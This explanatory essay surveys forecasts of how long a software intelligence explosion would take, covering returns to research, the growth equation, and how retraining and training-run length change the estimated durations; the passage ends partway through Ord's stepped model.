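# How long would an intelligence explosion take? Retraining, training-run length and the other assumptions behind the forecasts

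## How AI research could speed itself up, and what counts as its duration

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of ordinary progress fit into months. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

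Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an intelligence explosion requires the design step to repeat, with each system building a better one. How long the explosion lasts depends on how much each round improves the AI and on the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time.

AI companies have not yet fully automated their own research, but they have made progress. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

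### The loop

As AI systems get better and faster at research, they act like a larger research staff. That larger staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again.

The AI research workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily supply by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may not hold.

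Adding researchers may not make progress accelerate, because good ideas get harder to find. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

AI could also improve AI through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish a loop in which AI improves AI software, one in which AI designs better chips, and one in which AI and robots build more chips. These loops have very different time lags. Training a new frontier model takes about three months. Chip factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but would need perhaps a year to print as many chips as already exist, and a new factory takes years to build. So the software loop, which needs no physical construction,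 could run fastest. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

### The stages of making a model

Researchers look for better algorithms and data, and test their ideas in experiments that use chips. In the main training run, developers then train a new model from scratch, meaning that it starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learns from a very large body of data. In post-training, they train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task and learns from the attempts that succeed. Finally, the company puts the model to work, and if AI is speeding up its own research, that work includes research on the model's successor.

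Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a frontier training run takes about three months and that frontier models come out one to two years apart. By those figures, research takes up most of the time between models and training a modest part. The two can also overlap, since researchers can keep finding better algorithms while the next model trains.

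Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. Better prompts, better use of software tools and more efficient ways of running a model work immediately on an existing model. Post-training takes much less time than training from scratch, and gains in capability increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. If research could rely on such gains alone, a round of the loop might take much less than three months.

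### What doubles when software doubles

Software efficiency is how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of computation yields. When it doubles, the same result takes half the computation. Effective training compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company keeps the same chips but finds a training method that is twice as efficient, its effective training compute doubles. It can then train a smarter model with all its chips, or one as smart as before with half the computation.

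Papers define a doubling of software differently, so the times they give for one are not quite comparable. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count a doubling when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. They also count a smarter model as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as twice the copies would, though they call this conversion speculative. Chan and colleagues use training efficiency instead, and concede that nobody knows how best to weigh efficiency against capability. Ord objects that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out intelligence. On that view, such models give something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

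### Where the clock starts

Most of the simple models start at full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software. This definition covers a wide range of cases, from replacing each researcher with one slightly better system to replacing each with a million far better ones.

Davidson and Houlden measure the explosion from the point where there are 30 equally capable AI copies for each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They considered thresholds from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase and chose one in between because, with a low threshold, the explosion starts slowly and may last several years, during which the growing supply of chips (which they leave out) would matter a great deal. If the threshold is high, much of the explosion has already happened before the measurement begins.

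*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the present AI-driven speed-up at about 1.7 times. It defines the Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also measures takeoff from an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. An older takeoff model from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts earlier still, when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and stops at 100%.

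### Where the clock stops

Forethought measures the duration up to the point where AI capabilities become infinite in its equations. If each doubling takes the same fraction of the time that the previous one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. This is called singular growth. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. Something outside the equations, such as a physical limit, must take over before the date when capabilities would become infinite.

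Chan and colleagues stop when the pace of progress has risen tenfold, so that a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. They don't claim that this threshold defines an intelligence explosion, and in a note they leave a precise definition to future work.

Davidson and Houlden instead fix the period, at one year or four months, and ask how many years of progress at recent rates fit inside it. They count total AI progress, which they assume has come half from software and half from more computing power. With the stock of chips fixed, software has to supply all of the progress, so "three years of progress in one year" means six years of software progress in one year.

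The AI Futures Project measures duration as the time from one named capability to another. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), full automation is followed by the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over a company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The model defines artificial superintelligence by a similar standard, applied to virtually all cognitive tasks. These end points come closest to what most people want to know, but they depend on a rough conversion from research ability to general ability. The model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so its durations are not those of a pure software explosion.

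### One curve, several durations

In Chan and colleagues' curve, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, the recent pace, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, at which point the curve reaches infinity. Progress is ten times its initial pace after about 17 months.

In a second curve, for comparison, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster (Davidson and Houlden's median guess for the initial jump), and progress then continues at that speed. The named capability here is a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate would need a million times more effective training compute than full automation, or about 20 doublings.

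| End point | Accelerating curve | Steady curve at eight times the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pace ten times the recent one (Chan and colleagues) | 17 months | never |
| Six years of software progress within one year (Davidson and Houlden) | just under 19 months | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher, taken as 20 doublings (AI Futures Project) | just under 19 months | 11 months |
| Infinity (Forethought) | 19 months | never |

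On the steady curve, the same events can count as an explosion that takes nine months or as no explosion at all, depending on the end point. On the accelerating curve, the possible end points are close together because almost all the growth happens in the last few weeks, so using infinity as the end point changes the duration little. The starting point matters much more. The pace reaches infinity a little over nine months after it has doubled, but less than two months after it has risen tenfold.

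Forecasts are hard to compare when they measure different periods. Forethought has spreadsheets that calculate how long an explosion would take with and without the need to train new models. They start when software efficiency is doubling every month, which Forethought equates with about ten times the pace of early 2025. Chan and colleagues stop at ten times the pace of 2026. The 2026 pace is faster than that of early 2025, so the two periods overlap a little, but the two durations mostly cover different stretches of the same process.

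### What a sensitivity analysis asks

Even when the start and end points are fixed, an estimate of the duration is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the estimate changes when those numbers change. The analyst can vary one input while holding the others at their central values, or draw all of them at random many times and look at the spread of results.

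The accelerating curve has two inputs, the length of the first doubling and the ratio of each doubling's length to the last, and the forecast is much more sensitive to the ratio. If the first doubling is a fifth longer, the time to infinity also grows by a fifth, from 19 months to about 22. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 76%, an increase of slightly less than a fifth, the time grows to 45 months. At 100%, the curve never reaches infinity. Someone who is given only the 19-month figure can't see how much it depends on the ratio, correct it if they disagree with that ratio, or work out which measurement would be most useful.

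The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its April 2025 model had, and the group attributes more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. Part of the correction was to account for diminishing returns. The older equations implied that software progress never gets harder, an assumption the forecasters had not realised they were making. Varying the old model's inputs would not have exposed the mistake, because it was in the equations.

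## How long the loop takes when training time is ignored

The simplest forecasting models assume that each software improvement immediately makes the AI researchers better, without retraining. The duration of the loop then depends only on how fast research produces improvements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through an example with round numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas have gone, so the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes 75% as long, because there are twice as many researchers to write them. The doubling times add up to eight months,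 at which point efficiency becomes infinite. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. So progress accelerates only if the effort needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data and apply it to software. For AI research it is

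dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency rises. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger staff speeds up research at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed of research. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

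The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given staff can sustain. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

While people do the research, E grows because companies hire, but after full automation it grows because the software improves. The models therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. When A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI, this follows directly, because doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. When A measures training efficiency, improvements make the AI smarter instead of more numerous. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A,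 an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research as a single quantity. This equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Putting kA in place of E gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = C · A^(λ−β)

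where C combines the constants. The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1 the two forces cancel and efficiency grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort. Analysts can therefore estimate r before full automation by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

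### From the equation to a duration

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). For the pace to double, efficiency must therefore double

N = 1/(λ−β)

times. Since β equals λ/r, this is also r/(λ(r−1)), and with λ = 1 it becomes r/(r−1). In Forethought's example of the papers, r is about 1.7 and N about 2.4.

Solving the equation gives the time left until infinity, which is N divided by the current growth rate. A quantity with a constant growth rate doubles in 0.693 divided by that rate, so the total duration comes to

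1.44 × N × the first doubling time

The "first doubling time" in this formula is how long a doubling would take if the starting pace held. The real first doubling is a little shorter because the pace rises during it. If the known figure is this real length, the exact total is that figure divided by 1 − 2^(−1/N).

The time left is inversely proportional to the pace. So for any λ and β, half the total duration has passed by the time the pace has doubled, and nine tenths by the time it has risen tenfold.

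### Where the 17 months come from

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The difference is 0.39, so N is about 2.6. Each doubling multiplies the pace by about 1.31, so the next one takes about 76% as long.

A tenfold pace requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. For the first they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through software improvements alone. They round up to nine doublings and add up the times:

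4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

They treat 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling, which gives about 19 months to infinity. One could also treat it as the starting pace, since it comes from a measured trend. The formula with 1.44 then gives 16.6 months to infinity and 15 months to a tenfold pace. The difference between 19 and 16.6 months is small for an estimate this rough.

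The value of λ is a bigger problem. At 1.40, doubling the research staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers working in parallel would make one another more productive. The usual assumption is the opposite, and Tadepalli, for example, caps λ at 1 because parallel efforts overlap. Ho and Whitfill themselves call earlier estimates above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

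But the duration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. Redoing the calculation with the same r, about 1.39, and smaller values of λ gives:

| λ | β | N | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 2.6 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 6.0 | 89% | 37 months |

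Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 as their median. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but two people who agree on r can still disagree by a factor of two about how fast. If λ is at or below 1, the 17 months look somewhat too short, unless the starting pace is faster than Chan and colleagues assume.

### The starting pace

The loop may well take less time than the 17 months Chan and colleagues calculate. The duration is proportional to the first doubling time, and their figure of 4.5 months for that doubling describes research that people still largely direct. Their calculation includes no jump in pace when millions of AI researchers take over. Forethought roughly estimates a doubling time of one to two months after full automation, and uses one month in its examples. With a first doubling of one month, the 17 months shrink to just under four.

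Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes software progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The factor of eight comes from several rough methods. Five AI researchers estimated that full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. The average of about 5 implies a tenfold speed-up of software progress if software accounts for half of all progress. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of speed-up one by one, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

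All of these figures are far below what the growth equation alone would give. With 900 times the research labour, the pace would jump 900-fold if λ is 1, and almost 14,000-fold if λ is 1.40. Ho and Whitfill point out that in the equation an infinite staff would make infinite progress immediately, whereas real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and have to make some discoveries in order. Economists designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It may still describe how progress builds from one doubling to the next, but it is a poor guide to the pace when the workforce suddenly multiplies. Forecasters therefore need another source for the starting pace, and so far they have mostly asked people to guess it.

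### What happens as r approaches 1

With λ fixed at 1, the time to infinity depends on r and the first doubling as follows:

| r | N | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 12 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 2 | 15 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.4 | 3.5 | 25 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 | 41 months | 9 months |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6 years | 16 months |
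| 1.05 | 21 | 11.5 years | 31 months |

As r falls towards 1, the duration grows without limit. A forecaster who is unsure whether r is 2 or 3 can still give a useful estimate, because the two durations differ by about a quarter, but the durations for 1.05 and 1.2 are too far apart for an estimate spanning them to be much use.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought gives the example of r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, before the slowdown becomes pronounced. With r = 3 and the same first month, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. A forecast of only the first few doublings depends more on the starting pace than on r.

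Davidson and Houlden's central values combine a very fast start with weak acceleration. In their version, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last, where p is λ scaled down because experiments also need computing power. Their central values are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the last and N is 20. If the first doubling took 11 days and r stayed at 1.2, all the doublings together would still take only about 11 months.

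They assume that software has a ceiling, so their model lowers r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. On their median guess, progress speeds up at first and begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. The time to infinity therefore only summarizes how sharp the early acceleration is. The steady decline of r is a guess, and they acknowledge that it could be too aggressive or too conservative.

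### What the data say about r

The best data on returns to software research come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each update makes it. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into savings in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that they found an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the true value could be above it.

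In other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress over several years, and it measured research effort by the number of people writing relevant papers. It used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Each field supplied only one data point, so the starting range still strongly influences the result. Epoch AI therefore puts more weight on chess, although chess engines are very different from language models and so are not the most relevant case.

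Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest and the only one whose 90% interval lies entirely above 1.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
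| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | highest of the three fields | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision and reinforcement learning | at least 1.2 | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
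| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (assumed range) |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Most of the central values are above 1, and most of the intervals include 1. The central values are also high compared with those for other research. Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole and got 0.25 in its own replication.

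A central estimate above 1 can leave open both whether an explosion happens and how long it takes. In the growth equation with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the newest figure, Tadepalli's 1.07, gives about eight and a half years to infinity. Ho and Whitfill's lowest and highest central estimates give about 41 and 16 months. Tadepalli's figure covers only efficiency improvements, and in that model an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

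Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count research effort. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Its computing spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model training efficiency roughly tripled. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on computing power, these growth rates give an r of about 0.96. Switching from papers to one company's inputs moves the estimate for language models from clearly above 1 to just below it.

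The second measure has the reverse flaw, because it omits research done outside OpenAI that the company also draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. In general, a narrow measure of a young field grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base, so it gives a lower r. Ideally the data would show which measure is right, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Research effort surely matters, but the historical record is too short and too smooth to show how much.

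### Why the estimates of r may be too high

The main reason to doubt these estimates is that the number of researchers and their computing power both grew during the period studied. If the extra chips made some of the software progress possible, an estimate that attributes all of it to research effort is too high for a world where the stock of chips stays fixed.

One good reason to expect this is that some improvements work much better at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. Researchers may also have picked the easiest ideas at each scale, then moved to the next as they got more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved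 at similarly rapid rates, which suggests that they depend on each other. It concludes that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion through software alone. Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the effect of scale. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden take the slower figure as closer to what researchers would achieve without ever larger computers, so they multiply r by 9/16. This correction is rough because the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls over time, so OpenAI's measurement does not hold the scale of hardware constant either. Progress at a constant scale might be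 slightly faster.

This is one of several adjustments they make to the vision estimate of 1.4. They first double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows smarter models. They then raise it to about 4 to include gains from post-training, which the data leave out, and reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing. The correction for scale lowers it to 1.7. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns may worsen before full automation, which leaves 1.2. The upward adjustments are as speculative as the downward ones. The doubling, for instance, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

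With λ = 1, lowering r from 3 to 1.7 makes the time to infinity about 50% longer. Lowering it further to 1.2 more than doubles the time, even though the change in r is much smaller.

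## Adding a retraining step by counting doublings

In the simple models, every improvement reaches the AI researchers immediately. In practice, a better network design or training method helps only after a company has trained a new model with it, which takes months. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the objection that if each model can build only a somewhat better successor, and every successor needs a long training run, training limits the speed of the loop however fast the research goes.

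Suppose a company releases a new model every 12 months, after nine months of research and three of training. If AI researchers reduced the research time to zero, each new model would still take three months to train, so models could appear at most four times as often. Progress could speed up more than fourfold, because one model can contain many doublings of software efficiency. But Ord shows that if each generation takes a fixed amount of time, capabilities can't reach infinity in finite time, no matter how much each generation adds.

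Eth and Davidson reply that research could shift towards improvements that need no long training run, including direct changes to parts of an existing model. AI researchers might even abandon machine learning for systems they design explicitly. Ord doubts that the shortest loops can go far by themselves, because an AI that keeps redesigning the software around it will probably soon run out of gains if the underlying model never changes. So it matters how much an explosion would slow down if it needed new models.

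### One extra doubling

In a rough research note from March 2025, Forethought answers that training can get faster too. It works out how much retraining raises N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace. It treats the loop as research followed by retraining, so both steps must take half as long to double the overall pace. In the 12-month example, halving only the research time shortens the cycle to 7.5 months, which is 1.6 times as fast.

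Research doubles in speed after N doublings of software efficiency. Training doesn't automatically get shorter, because companies normally use better training methods to get a smarter model from the same amount of computation. But a company could use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, and so in half the time. The overall pace then doubles after N + 1 doublings: N to make the AI smarter and one to shorten training.

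Forethought's best guess is that N is about 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. Retraining raises it from 5 to 6, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario where N is 1, retraining raises it to 2, and acceleration takes twice as long.

For a given starting pace, the time to infinity is proportional to N, so retraining multiplies it by (N + 1)/N. The cost is one doubling in every scenario, which matters most where few doublings were necessary in the first place:

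| N without retraining | Corresponding r if λ is 1 | N with retraining | Increase in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite (ideas never get harder to find) | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 11 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 21 | 5% |

If software initially doubles once a month, retraining raises the time to infinity from 1.4 to 2.9 months when N is 1, and from about 14 to 16 months when N is 10. Davidson and Houlden's central values give an N of 20, so by this calculation retraining would hardly change their forecast.

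In Chan and colleagues' calculation, reaching a tenfold pace takes 17 months and N is about 2.6. Retraining raises N to 3.6, so each doubling takes 82% as long as the last instead of 76%, and reaching a tenfold pace requires 12 doublings instead of nine. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the total is about 23 months.

### How infinitely many training runs fit into a finite time

Eth and Davidson make a similar argument by adding up the training runs. If each run takes a fraction k of the time that the previous one took, all the runs together take

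(length of the first run) / (1 − k)

With a first run of two months, training takes a total of 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75. Research time adds to these totals if research and training happen one after the other.

The value of k depends partly on how often the company retrains. If N is 5 and one doubling in six goes into speed, a company that trains a new model after every doubling has a k of about 0.89, and its training runs add up to 18 months. If it waits for four doublings each time, k is about 0.63 and the total falls to about five and a half months. But waiting means that older models do the research for longer.

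### Overlap between research and training

Forethought acknowledges that the two steps would overlap in reality. In the 12-month example, complete overlap would let the company release a model every nine months. Each model would be three months out of date on release, because it would lack whatever the researchers had found during its training. Ord suggests that an equation could describe this kind of loop by making the current pace of progress depend on how capable the AI was one generation time ago.

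Overlapping research with training therefore makes the delay shorter than Forethought's count implies, but a fixed stock of chips limits how much shorter. Chips that are training the next model can't also run experiments or AI researchers. If research and training each get half the chips, each goes more slowly than it would with all of them.

### Halving the time as well as the computation

Halving the computation in a training run does not always halve the time it takes. A training run is a long series of updates to the model's weights, each building on the one before. If a better method needs half as many updates, the same chips finish in half the time. If it needs just as many updates but half the computation for each, the company can halve the time only by finishing each update twice as fast, which means dividing the work more finely among its chips. At some point the chips would spend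 much of their time waiting for one another.

Forethought assumes that companies can spread the work widely enough, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. For example, if halving the training time took two doublings of efficiency instead of one, the same count would give N + 2, so an N of 5 would become 7.

### Sudden automation

The count also assumes that, from the start, training runs get shorter by the same factor as research speeds up. By the time research is ten times faster, a three-month run would take about nine days. If AI takes over research gradually, companies have time to make this adjustment.

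If full automation comes suddenly, the first training run may still take three months. In the 12-month example, making research ten times faster cuts it to just under a month, but the whole cycle still takes 3.9 months. The overall pace only triples, and training takes up three quarters of the cycle. Forethought's spreadsheets start from a similar situation. In them, with a first run of 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long with retraining as without it, rather than 20% longer.

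Companies could respond with shorter training runs. As Eth and Davidson point out, the length of a run is a compromise between finishing early and other considerations, such as the price of computing power and how fast companies expect it to fall. During an explosion a model would soon be out of date, so finishing early would matter much more.

But cutting a run from 12 weeks to three, with the same chips and methods, gives up two doublings of effective training compute. If software efficiency doubles every month, the company makes up the loss in about two months. The first fully automated researcher may be only just good enough for the job, though, and a model with a quarter of its effective training compute might need human help again.

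### What the extra doubling costs

The most doubtful step in the argument is trading efficiency gains for faster training. Forethought counts the doubling used to speed up training only as one more doubling to find. But in the growth equation, finding that doubling also uses up easy ideas, as finding any other would, without adding to the research workforce.

If N is 5 and λ is 1, then β is 0.8. After six doublings, one of them spent on training speed, research labour has doubled five times and is 32 times as large. But researchers have used up the ideas behind all six doublings, and each doubling cuts the pace that a given workforce can sustain to about 57% of its previous level. Six such reductions bring the factor of 32 down to about 1.15, so research is only about 15% faster than at the start, when it should be twice as fast.

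Ten doublings are needed to double the pace of research and halve the training time. Nine enlarge the workforce and one shortens training. Retraining therefore doubles the duration in this example instead of adding 20%.

In general, retraining turns N into

(1 + λ) × N

which is the same as N + 1 + βN. Forethought's N + 1 is exact only when β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. With this correction the proportional delay depends on λ and no longer on N, so retraining does not hit the fastest scenarios hardest. It slows fast and slow explosions by the same factor, as long as λ is the same.

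The next table applies both counts to a tenfold pace, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and the same r of about 1.39 throughout:

| λ | Without retraining | N + 1 | (1 + λ) × N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 17 months | 23 months | 38 months |
| 1.00 | 23 months | 29 months | 44 months |
| 0.60 | 37 months | 42 months | 57 months |

The last column is probably somewhat too pessimistic. It is based on the assumption that research labour grows only when companies train better models, but companies can also add AI researchers without retraining, by running an existing model more efficiently.

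Eth and Davidson partly anticipate the problem. They note that progress accelerates less quickly if companies spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter runs, and they concede that it might be impossible to keep r above 1 while each run gets shorter than the last. The growth equation gives the condition. If a share f of the doublings goes into training speed, progress accelerates only if

r × (1 − f) > 1

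In one of their examples, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the company uses this to make runs a third as long and to put ten times as much effective computation into each model. That uses about a third of the doublings to shorten runs, so progress would keep accelerating only if r were above about 1.5. With an r of 1.2, the company could use at most one doubling in six this way if progress were to keep accelerating.

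If r is above 1, some share is always small enough to satisfy the condition. Forethought's main conclusion, that retraining does not stop progress from accelerating, therefore still holds, provided that training can keep getting shorter. However, the correction invalidates the estimate of a 20% delay.

Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, put λ at about 0.4 in a forum discussion about r. At that value, an explosion with retraining would take 1.4 times as long as one without.

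The delay also grows if one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of software, as Davidson and Houlden assume when they adjust r for smarter models. N counts doublings of software, so a company that halves its training time gives up two of them. Even Forethought's simple count would then give N + 2, or a 40% delay when N is 5. If the growth equation also accounts for the ideas used up, the explosion takes 1 + 2λ times as long, which is 80% longer when λ is 0.4.

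## What happens if training time cannot keep falling

All the calculations so far that include retraining depend on training runs getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates. Ord thinks the feedback loop is very unlikely to become arbitrarily short, and works out what happens once it stops shrinking. Progress can still accelerate, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, and it is slower than the smooth curves predict.

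### Steps instead of a smooth curve

The growth equation has no term for the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better AI researcher, so nobody can vary that time to see how it affects the forecast.

Ord compares the loop to a microphone near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps that short are hard to hear, and a smooth equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

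A step-by-step equation puts them back:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is the AI's capability after n cycles of the loop, and f gives the gain from the next cycle. By itself, this equation never reaches infinity, because a finite number of cycles can only add a finite number of finite gains. If f(A) is A², for example, the smooth version reaches infinity at a finite date, while the stepped version, starting from 1, gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, and stays finite at every later step.

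Ord turns cycles into dates by giving each cycle its own length. The generation time T_n is the length of the nth cycle, and the cycle's end date is the sum of all generation times through T_n.

Ord's paper uses r for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1 + λ − β, while r here means the returns to research, λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. With Chan and colleagues' values both are about 1.39, but only because their β is almost exactly 1, where the two formulas give the same result.

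### The condition for reaching infinity

Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity:

ΣT_n < ∞ and ΣΔA_n = ∞

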